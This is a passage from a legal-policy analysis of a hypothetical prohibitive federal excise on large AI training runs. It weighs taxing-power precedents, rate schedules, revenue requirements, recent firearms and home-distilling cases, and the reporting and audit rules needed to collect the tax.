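*Sanchez* is the government's best precedent for a very high rate, but its account of the marijuana tax did not hold up well. At the argument in *United States of America v. Henry Preston Covington* (1968), the government's lawyer said that people who could not legally handle marijuana under state law could not register or pay the tax in advance, so for them the act was an absolute prohibition. He called the charge a "prohibitory tax" and compared it to the taxes on state bank notes and yellow margarine. On that reading, an ordinary buyer had no lawful choice, and the Court today would be much less likely to call the charge a tax.

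About 90 people and firms were registered by then, and the act raised $177,000 in total in fiscal year 1967. The act suppressed the legal trade but left a large illegal one. In 1969 the Court held that people could refuse to comply with the act because complying would incriminate them, and the next year Congress replaced it with a direct ban.

### What NFIB left standing

*NFIB* left these decisions standing. Chief Justice Roberts cited *Sanchez* and *Sonzinsky* as cases upholding openly regulatory taxes. He noted that federal and state taxes can make up more than half the retail price of cigarettes, partly to encourage people to quit. He also said that more often and more recently, the Court had declined to look closely at a tax's regulatory motive or effect. But he repeated *Bailey*'s warning that a charge can become so punitive that it stops being a tax.

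The idea that every tax regulates to some degree therefore still holds. The rule against searching for hidden motives also mostly survives, because the Court in *NFIB* examined how the charge worked, not why Congress wanted it. *McCray*'s refusal to consider the amount of a tax is in the most doubt, because the amount was one of the factors in *NFIB*. However, the Court did not say that an unreasonable amount would have invalidated the charge.

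Commentators differ on how far the old deference goes. In an encyclopedia entry titled *Sonzinsky v. United States*, Levy (1986) concluded that the spirit of *Bailey* was dead by 1937. Another entry with the same title, on gun-rights scholar David Kopel's website, says that *Kurth Ranch* implicitly repudiated the Court's refusal in *Sonzinsky* to notice obvious motives. That is too strong, since *Kurth Ranch* was a double jeopardy case. But the Court in *NFIB* quoted *Kurth Ranch* on when a tax becomes a penalty, so Levy's conclusion no longer looks right either.

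The dates of the decisions also matter. Cooter and Siegel point out that the Court had little reason to rethink the line between taxes and penalties until it began to restrict the commerce power again in 1995. Upholding the marijuana tax in 1950 gave Congress almost no additional power, because Congress could have regulated most of the trade by other means. Upholding a compute tax after a ruling against a ban on AI training would give Congress much more.

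Lower courts have not ruled on a very high tax rate since 2012. In *Liberty University v. Lew* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld the charge on large employers that do not offer health insurance, partly as a tax. In *United States v. Cox* (2018), another appeals court upheld the firearms law and treated *Sonzinsky* as still binding. Neither charge was high enough to end the activity it applied to.

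### Medicare's 1,900% excise

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 set the highest tax rate in modern federal law. The act lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some expensive drugs, and a manufacturer that refuses to negotiate, or to accept the resulting price, owes an excise tax on its sales of the drug to Medicare patients.

The law states the rate in an unusual way, as a share of the price and the tax added together. If that share is p, then:

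tax = price × p ÷ (1 − p)

| Time out of compliance | Share in the law | Tax on a $100 drug | Rate on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 90 days | 65% | $186 | 186% |
| Days 91 to 180 | 75% | $300 | 300% |
| Days 181 to 270 | 85% | $567 | 567% |
| After 270 days | 95% | $1,900 | 1,900% |

The top rate of 1,900% is nominal because a manufacturer that does not bill the tax separately would not owe 19 times what it collects. Under 2023 guidance, the IRS treats the amount charged as including the tax. If the manufacturer charged $100, $95 would be tax and $5 would be the price, so it would lose nearly all its revenue from those sales.

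Congress's official estimators expected the excise to raise nothing, because they assumed that every manufacturer would negotiate. The manufacturers of the first ten drugs all signed agreements in 2023. The Congressional Budget Office expected the negotiations to save about $98.5 billion over ten years, and the excise passed through budget reconciliation. This shows that a tax with no expected revenue can pass that way if it enforces a program that saves a lot of money, but the example excise has no such program behind it.

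Drug companies have argued in court that the excise is a fine that forces them to accept the government's price. Federal appeals courts rejected several challenges to the program in 2025, mostly because companies do not have to sell to Medicare. In Novartis's case, the court held that it could not consider whether the excise was an excessive fine. It relied on the Anti-Injunction Act, which generally requires people to pay a tax before suing for a refund, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) explained in *NFIB*. Because no manufacturer had paid the excise, there was no refund to sue for.

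These rulings therefore do not establish that a 1,900% rate is valid under the taxing power. Congress can set conditions on what Medicare buys, which gives the Medicare excise a second source of support, as the currency power did for the tax on bank notes. Without that support, the Medicare excise would look vulnerable because it enforces a course of conduct, it rises the longer a company holds out, and nobody expected it to be paid. The example excise is better designed, but a government lawyer should not cite the Medicare rate as proof that any rate is allowed.

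### Three rates for the example excise

At the assumed price of computing, each unit of 10^24 operations costs $1.4 million. A rate of $0.14 million per unit is therefore a 10% tax on the computing above the threshold, $1.4 million is a 100% tax, and $14 million is a 1,000% tax. A run of 10^27 operations costs $1.4 billion and has 900 taxable units:

| Rate per unit | Tax on the run | Tax as a share of the run's cost |
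|---|---|---|
| $0.14 million | $126 million | 9% |
| $1.4 million | $1.26 billion | 90% |
| $14 million | $12.6 billion | 900% |

The last column is slightly below the nominal rates because the first 100 units are untaxed. For a run of any size:

tax ÷ cost of run = (r ÷ c) × (1 − T ÷ C)

Here c is the cost of computing one unit, and the other letters are as before. Half of a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is taxable, so the middle rate would add 50% to its cost. The same rate would add 98% to the cost of a run of 5 × 10^27 operations.

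Placed among the precedents in rough order of weight, the three rates look like this:

| Charge | Tax as a share of the price | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| **Example excise, $0.14 million** | 10% | |
| State bank notes | 10% each time a bank paid them out | Upheld, partly under the currency power |
| Colored margarine | About 65% to 80% | Upheld |
| **Example excise, $1.4 million** | 100% | |
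| White phosphorus matches | Probably over 100% | Never reached the Supreme Court |
| **Example excise, $14 million** | 1,000% | |
| Marijuana, unregistered buyers | About 400% to 1,200% on the street, 8,000% in bulk | Upheld |
| Medicare drug excise | 186% to 1,900% | Not decided under the taxing power |

The lowest rate is the same percentage as the tax on bank notes but would have a much weaker effect. The bank tax took more than a bank could earn from a year's lending, while this tax would take only 2.5% of the $5 billion that the developer in the earlier example expected to gain from the larger model. No court is likely to call this a penalty, but it would not stop many developers.

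The middle rate, a tax equal to the price before tax, has good support. The tax makes up half of the total price, close to the share in the cigarette taxes that Roberts described without any sign of disapproval. It would take about a quarter of the developer's $5 billion gain, which would discourage a company unsure whether a large run will be profitable but be bearable for one that is confident.

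The highest rate is within the range the Court accepted in *Sanchez*, but the tax would be two and a half times the developer's gain. Paying stops making sense for this developer at about $5.6 million per unit ($5 billion divided by 900), which is four times the cost of the computing. Below that rate, paying is still a "reasonable financial decision" in the sense of *NFIB*. Above it, the government could expect to collect the tax only from another developer with more to gain.

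Suppose five developers each choose between a training run of 10^27 operations and an untaxed run of 10^26, and the larger model is worth an extra $1 billion, $2 billion, $5 billion, $8 billion and $20 billion to them, respectively. At the lowest rate all five pay the tax, and the Treasury collects $630 million. At the middle rate four pay a total of $5.04 billion. At the highest rate only one pays, and the Treasury collects $12.6 billion. In this example the tax that stops four of the five large runs also raises the most money, which would help the government in court. But Congress would be relying on one company's private forecast. If the most optimistic developer expected a gain of $10 billion instead of $20 billion, the highest rate would raise nothing and would be much harder to defend.

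A graduated rate would reduce that risk. Congress could charge $1.4 million per unit up to 10^27 operations and $14 million per unit beyond that. The tax on a run of 10^27 operations would still be $1.26 billion, while the tax on a run of 2 × 10^27 would be $15.26 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 1900 the Court upheld an inheritance tax whose rates rose with the size of the inheritance. A challenger would probably attack the top rate separately, so the law should make the two rates separable, as the firearms law did with its taxes. It should also say that the lower rate applies to the whole run if a court strikes down the higher one. Otherwise the largest runs could end up with the smallest tax relative to their cost.

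The burden of any rate Congress picks will change over time. The $200 firearms transfer tax never rose with inflation. According to the Silencer Shop Foundation's complaint, $200 in 1934 is worth about $5,000 today, so the tax had lost about 96% of its real value by the time Congress set it to zero for most of the firearms it covered. Inflation would erode the example excise in the same way, and growing profits from AI would erode its deterrent effect faster, even if cheaper chips made the tax larger relative to the cost of computing. Congress could tie the rate to inflation through a formula in the law, which would leave the Treasury little discretion. Tying it to developers' expected profits would keep the deterrent steadier, but that formula would be evidence that Congress intended nobody to pay the tax.

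## Making sure the tax still raises revenue

Suppose the five developers in the earlier example all cut their training runs to 10^26 operations to avoid the excise. The tax would have stopped the training that worried Congress, but the Treasury would collect nothing. That would make the tax harder to defend in court, because in *NFIB* the Supreme Court called producing at least some revenue "the essential feature of any tax".

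The amount can be tiny, since the Court cited its 1953 list of taxes that had raised very little. But a tax can also bring in nothing at all, for one of three reasons:

- Congress sets the rate to zero.
- The rate is above zero, but the government refuses to accept payment.
- Anyone can pay, but nobody does.

If a prohibitive tax on AI training raises no money, the most likely reason is that nobody pays it. No court has directly decided what happens in that case. The most relevant decisions are those on zero rates and refused payments.

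### How silencers lost their tax

In July 2025 Congress passed a large budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. From January 1, 2026, it cut the National Firearms Act's $200 tax to zero for making or transferring silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and a group of unusual concealable weapons such as pen guns. It kept the $200 tax on machine guns and destructive devices, as well as a yearly tax of $500 or $1,000 on businesses that import, make or deal in any of these weapons.

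Congress left the supporting rules in place. Someone buying an untaxed silencer still had to give the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) fingerprints and a photograph, notify local police and wait for approval. Violators faced up to ten years in prison.

Gun owners, manufacturers, gun-rights groups and 15 states sued, and on August 5, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for them in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. Since *Sonzinsky*, courts had upheld registration because it helped the government collect a tax. Judge James Wesley Hendrix held that for these weapons there was no longer any tax to collect, so the taxing power could not support the rules. He added that the Constitution lets Congress tax to pay debts and provide for the country's defense and welfare, and that a tax raising no money does neither.

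### Why the tax on dealers could not save registration

The government pointed out that the yearly tax on gun businesses still raised money. It argued that registration helped ATF collect this tax, because someone who repeatedly makes or sells silencers is probably running a business and should be paying it.

Hendrix rejected this argument partly because of how Congress had organized the act. Gun businesses register under a separate section, which nobody had challenged, and those that pay the yearly tax are mostly exempt from the taxes on making and transferring guns. In *Sonzinsky*, the Supreme Court had also said that the government could collect each of the act's taxes independently.

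Hendrix also found the government's evidence weak. In 2025, ATF rejected 691 applications because of problems with the yearly tax, while people transferred about 2.2 million weapons, so registration exposed a possible problem in at most 0.03% of transfers. From 2016 to 2020, businesses already subject to the yearly tax made between 87.5% and 98.5% of the weapons that later became untaxed, depending on the type. Hendrix concluded that the rules were not "plainly adapted" to collecting the yearly tax, as the Necessary and Proper Clause requires. Otherwise, he warned, Congress could charge grocers $1 a year and then make everyone who wanted broccoli submit fingerprints to check whether they were secretly grocers.

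The 0.03% figure is weaker evidence than Hendrix suggests. Perhaps few applications had problems because businesses knew that ATF would check them. His argument from the structure of the act is more convincing and applies directly to AI. If Congress cut the example excise to zero but kept a $10,000 yearly license fee for AI developers, the fee probably couldn't justify detailed reports on every training run, because the reports have to help collect a tax that still raises money.

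### Why the court would not turn to the commerce power

The government also argued that Congress could require registration under its commerce power. The plaintiffs had attacked the rules in general, not just as they applied to particular people, so they had to show that the rules were invalid in every situation. Companies sell silencers across state lines, and Congress can surely regulate those sales. If Hendrix had considered the commerce power, the plaintiffs would probably have lost.

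Hendrix refused to consider the commerce power because he found no sign that Congress had used it. The 1934 act's preamble describes a tax, the act is part of the tax code, and the disputed rules never mention interstate commerce. Two other sections do mention interstate transport or imports, which suggested to Hendrix that Congress had left commerce out of the rest on purpose. Four years later, Congress passed another firearms law that did rely on the commerce power. Hendrix also noted that judges in 1934 would almost certainly have rejected that power as a basis for the act.

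This is the most doubtful part of the ruling, and a higher court might well have disagreed with it. Courts normally try to read a law in a way that makes it constitutional, and in *NFIB* the Supreme Court upheld as a tax something that Congress had called a penalty. Hendrix answered that the charge in *NFIB* at least worked like a tax, while nothing in the disputed firearms rules looked like a regulation of commerce. But his own appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had said in *United States v. Ardoin* (1994) that the commerce power could support the act. Hendrix decided that this statement did not bind him because it had not been necessary to the result, came before *Lopez*, and conflicted with earlier Fifth Circuit decisions.

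### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling protects only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, along with the 15 states and their agencies. It covers customers only when they deal with the plaintiff businesses, and does not cover people who merely support the gun-rights groups. Hendrix said he could not go further because of *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court rejected injunctions that protect people outside a case.

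No appeals court will review his decision. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to appeal, according to unnamed sources cited in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*. The department confirmed in early October that it would not appeal, Hutchison (2026) reported in *Trump DOJ confirms it will not appeal historic ruling ending red tape*. It has since said it will stop enforcing certain provisions of the act, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law*.

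Other judges don't have to follow Hendrix, and a court in Missouri might not. In *Brown v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri asked both sides to discuss whether Congress can make people register if they owe no tax themselves. It also asked which test applies under the Necessary and Proper Clause, because the appeals court for Missouri has required only that a law be "rationally related" to its aim. The link between registration and the yearly tax on gun businesses might satisfy that easier test.

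The Missouri court does not appear to have ruled yet. A similar case was continuing in Kentucky in August, and the Justice Department had defended the act in both cases, as Diaz (2026) reported in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*. If the department stops defending it, an appeals court may not decide the issue for some time.

### The health insurance charge at zero

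A 2017 tax law cut the charge in *NFIB* to zero from 2019 but left in place the requirement to have health insurance. In *Texas v. United States* (2019), the Fifth Circuit held, two to one, that the taxing power no longer supported the requirement, mainly because the charge raised no revenue.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two, in *California v. Texas* (2021). It held that the challengers had no standing to sue because the government could no longer penalize people who went without insurance, so it did not decide whether a tax of zero is still a tax. The dissenters, Justices Alito and Gorsuch, would have held the insurance requirement unconstitutional, and Hendrix relied on Alito's opinion.

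Standing was easy to show in the silencer case because the plaintiffs faced prison if they ignored the rules. AI developers would be in a similar position if Congress cut the example excise to zero but kept its reporting rules and criminal provisions. A later Congress could make that cut by simple majority through reconciliation, as Congress did for silencers. Developers could then sue to escape the reporting rules, even if Congress never voted to repeal them. That is a serious weakness if the government depends on those reports to know who is training large models.

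The same problem could arise by accident if Congress let the Treasury adjust the rate, so the law should set a minimum rate above zero.

### When the government refuses payment

In 1986 Congress banned private possession of newly made machine guns but left the $200 tax on them in place. ATF stopped accepting applications to register new machine guns or pay the tax, but prosecutors still charged people under the tax law with making, transferring or possessing unregistered ones. Defendants argued that the government had made registration impossible.

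Courts split on that defense. In *United States v. Rock Island Armory* (1991), a federal trial court in Illinois dismissed charges because registering new machine guns no longer helped the government collect any tax. In *United States v. Dalton* (1992), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned a conviction. It held that the government cannot fairly punish someone for not doing something it forbids them to do, and it agreed that the registration rule had lost its basis in the taxing power.

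The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Jones* (1992). It reasoned that people could obey both laws by avoiding new machine guns, and that Congress can tax an activity even after banning it. In *Ardoin*, the Fifth Circuit followed *Jones* and said the act could rest on a "preserved, but unused, power to tax". One judge dissented in part, and Hendrix later quoted his view that courts should not uphold a law under a power Congress did not use.

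*Jones* has been the more influential decision, but relying on it for an AI tax would be risky. The courts in *Jones* and *Ardoin* did not have to consider *NFIB*, which made revenue and a lawful choice central to what counts as a tax. Machine guns were also illegal under a separate ban, whereas the example excise is a fallback for a time when Congress might have no power to ban frontier training. If the government then refused a developer's payment, the developer would have no lawful way to train a large model.

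The tax could fail to raise revenue if Congress passed both a ban and a tax and the IRS decided not to process returns for illegal runs. It could also fail if developers needed a certificate before they could pay and an agency never issued one. The law should require the IRS to accept payment from any developer that files a complete return, without asking another agency for approval.

### When anyone can pay but nobody does

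A developer challenging a tax that nobody pays would start with the wording of *NFIB*, where the Court said that a tax "produces" revenue, not that it could produce some. Hendrix also wrote that Congress cannot use its taxing power unless the tax raises at least some money. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld protective tariffs on the understanding that their motive and effect were to secure revenue. A tax that had raised nothing for years would lack that effect, and under Cooter and Siegel's theory it would be equivalent to a penalty.

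The government could answer that a zero rate can never raise money, whereas with a tax of $14 million per unit, a developer owes money as soon as it trains a large enough model. Courts have upheld taxes that raised very little, and in *Sonzinsky* the Supreme Court refused to speculate about how far a tax would restrict the taxed activity.

The challenger's rule would also be hard to apply. If a tax were invalid in any year when nobody paid it, the example excise would lapse as soon as it deterred all the training it covered. A developer could then train a large model without paying, and the tax could never raise money again. A developer challenging its own bill would usually have to pay first and sue for a refund, so the case would be about a tax that someone had paid. The developer might avoid that difficulty by challenging only the reporting rules.

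Courts would probably uphold the excise against this objection if Congress could reasonably have expected some revenue when it passed the law. They would be less likely to uphold it if official estimators had predicted no revenue, as they did for the Medicare drug excise, and the sponsors had celebrated that prediction.

Expected revenue can be substantial even when the most likely amount in any one year is zero. Suppose estimators think there is a 10% chance each year that one developer will train with 10^27 operations and pay $12.6 billion. Expected revenue would be $1.26 billion a year, and the chance of at least one payment in ten years would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). This estimate would be good evidence that the tax can raise money, though it would depend on a guess about a handful of companies.

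### Designing the excise to raise some money

The safest way to show that a tax is payable is to choose a rate that more than one developer is likely to pay. In the earlier example, only one of the five developers would pay at $14 million per unit. At $8 million per unit, the tax on each large run would be $7.2 billion, so the developer expecting to gain $8 billion would pay too, and the Treasury would collect $14.4 billion. Congress would stop three large runs instead of four, but the revenue would no longer depend on one company's forecast.

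Congress could also tax the smaller runs that developers switch to. For instance, it could add a lower band from 10^25 to 10^26 operations at $14,000 per unit of 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the assumed cost of computing. With the highest rate above that band, the tax would be:

| Size of run | Tax in the lower band | Tax above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | None | None |
| 5 × 10^25 operations | $560,000 | None |
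| 10^26 operations | $1.26 million | None |
| 10^27 operations | $1.26 million | $12.6 billion |

If all five developers cut their runs to 10^26 operations, they would pay $6.3 million in total. After adjusting for inflation, that is more than 40 times what the firearms dealers in *Sonzinsky* paid in 1934. The lower band would also spread the tax across more companies, which would slightly weaken the objection that it singles out a few speakers. The main drawback is that more developers would have to file returns. But a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so the tax would still miss nearly all academic work, and developers that sell in Europe already have to watch the same threshold under the EU's AI Act.

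A challenger would argue that the two bands are separate taxes and that the upper one raises nothing. *Silencer Shop* partly supports that argument, because neither the tax on gun businesses nor the $200 tax on machine guns saved the rules for silencers. Congress can reduce the risk by writing one tax on one activity, with one rate schedule and one return. Every run above 10^26 operations would then owe tax in the lower band too, so the government would need training records to collect money that developers actually pay.

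If a court strikes down the higher rate, the lower one should still apply to the whole run, but the law should not describe the rates as two independent taxes. If the lower rate is only $14,000 per unit, the tax on a run of 10^27 operations would then fall from $12.6 billion to about $13.9 million. Congress might therefore want a fallback rate of $1.4 million for operations above 10^26.

The lower band makes the reporting rules much safer legally, but it does less to protect the upper rate. If a court thinks a $12.6 billion tax bill is a punishment, the additional $1.26 million the developer owes under the lower band will not change its mind.

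### Naming the commerce power too

Congress could protect the reporting rules further by stating that it relies on both its taxing power and its commerce power. The main objection is that such a statement should be unnecessary. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), a landlord challenged rent controls that Congress had extended after the Second World War. The trial court ruled for the landlord, partly because Congress had not said that it was using its war power. The Supreme Court reversed and said that a law's constitutionality does not depend on "recitals of the power which it undertakes to exercise".

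Under a broad reading of *Woods*, Hendrix should have considered the commerce power even though Congress had not mentioned it. He read *Woods* more narrowly, because the record there made clear that Congress was using the war power. He also cited a 1999 Supreme Court decision that had treated Congress's explicit choice of one power as ruling out another. Naming both powers could save the reporting rules if courts follow the narrow reading, and would do no harm if they follow the broad one.

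A general statement about interstate commerce at the start of the law may not be enough. In *Silencer Shop*, the firearms act's two references to interstate or foreign commerce hurt the government's case because they made the lack of such references in other provisions look deliberate. Each reporting rule should therefore have its own connection to commerce. One version would require reports from any developer that trains above the threshold and either uses chips bought or rented across state lines or offers the resulting model in interstate commerce. The rule should apply whether or not the developer owes tax.

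Federal gun law shows how a second constitutional basis can help. The Texas ruling left other federal laws untouched, including one that stops licensed dealers from selling short-barreled rifles and shotguns without specific authorization (Lickenbrock 2026, *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement*). That restriction is part of the Gun Control Act, which rests on the commerce power, so it did not depend on the $200 tax.

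However, a statement in the excise that cites the commerce power cannot extend that power. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law on violence against women, even though Congress had made detailed findings about the effect of that violence on interstate commerce. If the Court ruled that Congress could not regulate AI training as commerce, the reporting rules would again depend on the tax. The statement would be most useful in the more likely case, where the commerce power covers training but a later Congress cuts the tax to zero.

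Reporting rules that apply even when no tax is due would also be harder to pass through reconciliation, because they are less clearly part of collecting revenue. Sponsors might have to put them in a separate bill, which would probably need 60 votes in the Senate.

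## Collecting the tax and enforcing it

To collect the example excise, the IRS would have to find out who is planning a large training run, how many operations the run would use and whether the developer can pay. Tax returns alone would not give it enough information, so Congress would need to pass supporting rules. The taxing power covers such rules only if they help collect the tax, so a rule that mainly stops developers from training would need to rest on another constitutional power.

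### The reasonable-relation standard

The traditional test for rules that support a tax comes from *United States v. Doremus* (1919). A 1914 federal law taxed people who dealt in opium and cocaine products $1 a year and required most buyers to use official order forms. Doremus, a Texas doctor, had registered and paid the tax, but prosecutors charged him with selling 500 heroin tablets to an addict without a form. The trial court dismissed the charge because it thought the order-form rule had nothing to do with revenue.

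The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. It held that a rule is valid if it has "some reasonable relation" to the taxing power, even if Congress also had other purposes. The forms kept the drug trade in the open, where tax officials could inspect it, and made it harder for unregistered dealers to get drugs and resell them untaxed. The dissenters thought Congress was regulating something the Constitution left to the states.

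This is a generous standard, since a tax of $1 a year supported criminal rules for a whole trade. But in *Linder v. United States* (1925), the Court unanimously overturned the conviction of a doctor who had given an addict four tablets, because Congress could not use the drug tax to control how doctors practice medicine. In *United States v. Kahriger* (1953), the Court upheld a tax on people who take bets but said that courts may step in when a tax law contains provisions "extraneous to any tax need".

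A rule requiring developers to report how many operations they used would easily meet the standard, but one requiring them to report whether a model could help someone build a weapon would not, because the answer doesn't change the tax. If Congress wants safety reports, it should require them in a separate law based on the commerce power.

### The rules the excise needs

| Supporting rule | How it helps collect the tax | What would make it look like a ban |
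|---|---|---|
| Registration of large runs | Identifies who may owe tax | An agency can refuse to register a run |
| Usage logs | Show how many operations to tax | Developers must also prove the model is safe |
| Reports from cloud companies | Let the IRS check developers' figures | Cloud companies must turn customers away |
| Audits and inspections | Uncover false returns | Inspectors can stop a run for other reasons |
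| Payment or a bond in advance | Protects against developers that can't pay later | Nobody can get the payment accepted |
| Criminal penalties | Deter evasion | Training itself is the crime |

A developer could register any run that it expects to exceed 5 × 10^25 operations, half the tax threshold. Such a run costs about $70 million at the assumed price of computing, so few developers would have to register. The lower threshold would also catch runs that turn out larger than planned. Registration should take effect when the IRS receives the form, because if the IRS had to approve each run, it could stop training by not answering.

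The usage log for a training run should list the chips used, how long they ran, the number of operations and the model the run started from. Developers already save copies of a model during training. An auditor could repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy and check that the result closely matches the next copy, which would make it hard to invent a log afterwards.

**Reports from cloud companies.** A run of 10^27 operations takes about 694 million chip-hours on chips like those in the example. If a developer reported a run of 10^26 operations, which takes about 69 million, but cloud companies had rented it 694 million chip-hours, the IRS would ask what the other 625 million were for. If the developer said it had used them to serve customers, its logs would have to support that. Cloud companies should report any customer that rents at least, for example, 5 million chip-hours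 a year, which is well below the registration level, so that a developer can't hide a large run by renting from several of them.

Making cloud companies liable for the tax itself is riskier. Under the liquor tax, everyone with an interest in the use of a still is liable for the tax on what it produces. A similar rule for AI could leave a cloud company owing $12.6 billion, at the highest example rate, on a run that earned it $1.4 billion in rent. Cloud companies would refuse customers planning such runs, so the rule would work as a ban. They should be liable only if they rent out chips for a large run without getting the customer's registration number, a mistake they can easily avoid.

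**Audits and inspections.** The IRS should rely on warrants, and on summonses that a company can contest in court, rather than copy the inspection rules for liquor. Distillers must give tax officers keys, and officers may enter "at all times, as well by night as by day", according to The Tax Adviser's *Circuit courts split on home-distilling ban*. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, including liquor. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries and declined to add hotels, so courts would be unlikely to add AI.

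Ordinary tax law already provides most of the penalties. Willfully evading a federal tax carries up to five years in prison, and the civil penalty for fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax. A developer that hid a run of 10^27 operations at the middle rate would owe $1.26 billion in tax and a $945 million fraud penalty. The law creating the tax should not make training a model a crime or require a developer that has paid to delete its model.

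Congress could also give the government a claim on the trained model until the developer pays the tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fifth and Sixth Circuits Divided on Whether the Necessary and Proper Clause* (2026), the government has such a claim on distilled spirits from the moment they exist. But the IRS normally sells what it seizes, and selling a frontier model could give more people access to it, so the law should let the IRS block sales and transfers of the model instead.

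### The ban on home distilling

The Supreme Court is about to decide, in a case about home distilling, how far rules that support a tax can go. Americans may make beer or wine at home, but distilling spirits at home is punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, even for someone willing to pay the tax of $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol).

Congress first taxed spirits in 1791, and people evaded the tax from the start. According to the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a House committee estimated in 1867 that at least seven-eighths of the spirits made in the country had escaped the tax. Investigators had found small stills in attics, in cellars and among brewery machinery. Congress banned stills in homes in 1866 and tightened the restrictions in 1868. The current law also covers sheds and yards connected to homes, boats,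 places that make beer or wine, and most premises where someone runs another business.

In April 2026, two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about this law. Both held that the taxing power alone could not support it, because that power only lets Congress require people to pay money. They disagreed about whether the ban was a "necessary and proper" way to collect the tax.

### McNutt: a ban prevents taxable activity

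Scott McNutt legally distilled fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house and wanted to make spirits to drink. In 2014, federal officials thought he might have bought a still and warned him by letter that he could be prosecuted. He sued in Texas in 2023 with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association. On April 10, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled for them unanimously in *McNutt v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The Department of Justice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) reproduces Judge Edith Jones's opinion.

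The tax on spirits applies as soon as the spirits exist. Jones reasoned that the ban on home distilling prevents their production, so it reduces revenue and is not "plainly adapted" to collecting the tax. Home distillers also lacked the lawful choice described in *NFIB*, since they could only give up their hobby or risk prison.

She compared the ban with one that the Supreme Court struck down in *United States v. Dewitt* (1869). Congress had banned the sale of certain lamp oils, and the government argued that the ban would increase sales of other oils, which were taxed. The Court thought this connection to revenue too remote.

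Jones also held that the ban was not "proper", because it took over the states' power to regulate ordinary conduct. She wrote that if Congress could ban an activity at home because people might hide taxable income or goods there, it could ban home businesses and remote work.

Her opinion still allows strict rules. She accepted licensing and regulation of distilleries, because a distiller who follows those rules can make spirits and pay the tax. Home distillers would need licenses too. She suggested that the government could tax a distillery's capacity instead of its output, an idea Congress had considered before the ban. The equivalent for AI would be a tax on chips, which might count as a direct tax.

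### Ream: a ban guards against evasion

John Ream, who owns a brewery in Ohio, wanted to distill whiskey at home. The Cato Institute (2026), which supports his case, says he would gladly register a still and pay the liquor tax. On April 21, 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled against him in *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury, et al.*, holding that the ban on home distilling is a necessary and proper means of collecting the tax. One of the three judges dissented because he thought Ream had no standing to sue.

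Judge Raymond Kethledge's majority opinion relied on *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule that packages of taxed tobacco could contain only tobacco. The Court said that Congress may make any rule for manufacturing and handling taxed goods that is "not in itself unreasonable". Kethledge thought the ban was clearly reasonable, because stills are easier to hide in homes than in licensed distilleries, and homes are harder to search.

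He also rejected the claim that the ban must reduce revenue. For every home distiller who would pay the tax, many others would not, and the ban might lead people to buy taxed spirits instead. Suppose 100 people would each make ten proof gallons a year at home if they could, and ten of them would pay the tax. Without a ban, the government would collect $1,350. If a ban led 20 of them to buy the same amount from licensed distilleries instead, it would collect $2,700. The weakest part of Jones's opinion is that it counts the tax honest home distillers would have paid but not the tax a ban might bring in from everyone else.

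Kethledge's opinion is narrower than its result suggests. He emphasized that the decision depended on facts peculiar to liquor, including a history of tax evasion as old as the country, and he called alcohol a class by itself, "or very close to it". The same reasoning would not necessarily let Congress tax bread and then ban home baking.

### The case at the Supreme Court

The Fifth Circuit declined to rehear *McNutt* in June, and in August the government asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Court granted review on October 19. It will decide whether the ban on distilling in homes and the other listed places is necessary and proper for carrying out Congress's power to lay and collect taxes.

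The government argues that the Fifth Circuit looked only at people who stop distilling rather than comply. On that reasoning, even requiring distillers to register would reduce revenue, because some would stop rather than register. The government says the right question is whether a rule makes the tax easier to collect from people who follow it, and that moving stills out of homes clearly does. It would leave Congress to judge whether the extra revenue outweighs the loss. It also points out that *Dewitt* concerned a ban on an untaxed product, and that the Court distinguished the rules for distilling because they applied to the taxed product.

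*Could you soon make your own moonshine?* (Scribner, 2026) reports the challengers' argument that Congress went too far by using a measure against fraud by commercial distillers to ban distilling at home. In the Fifth Circuit, they also argued that the ban takes away their choice to pay the tax. Their best answer to the government's point about registration is that anyone can register a still, but someone who distills at home has no way to comply with a ban on stills in houses.

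The government has stopped relying on the commerce power in both cases. Ream's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Court to overrule or clarify *Raich*, the marijuana case, but the question the Court accepted in *McNutt* concerns only taxes. The decision should therefore show what Congress can do to collect a tax when it has no other power to rely on, which is the situation a compute tax is meant for.

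The Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026) shows that on November 25 the challengers got until January 13, 2027, to file their main brief. The Court will probably hear argument after that and rule by early July.

One of the government's best arguments for the ban on home distilling would be hard to reuse for AI. Congress may not use tax collection as a pretext for something outside its powers, and the government says nobody has suggested that Congress wanted to ban home distilling for its own sake. Sponsors of a prohibitive AI tax, by contrast, would want less training. Courts usually ignore that kind of motive when they judge a tax, but they may give it more weight when they judge the rules attached to it.

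### Requiring payment before a run starts

Congress could require developers to pay the tax before starting a large run. This would protect the government against companies that train a model and then go bankrupt. Similarly, people must already pay the federal firearms tax before making or transferring a weapon.

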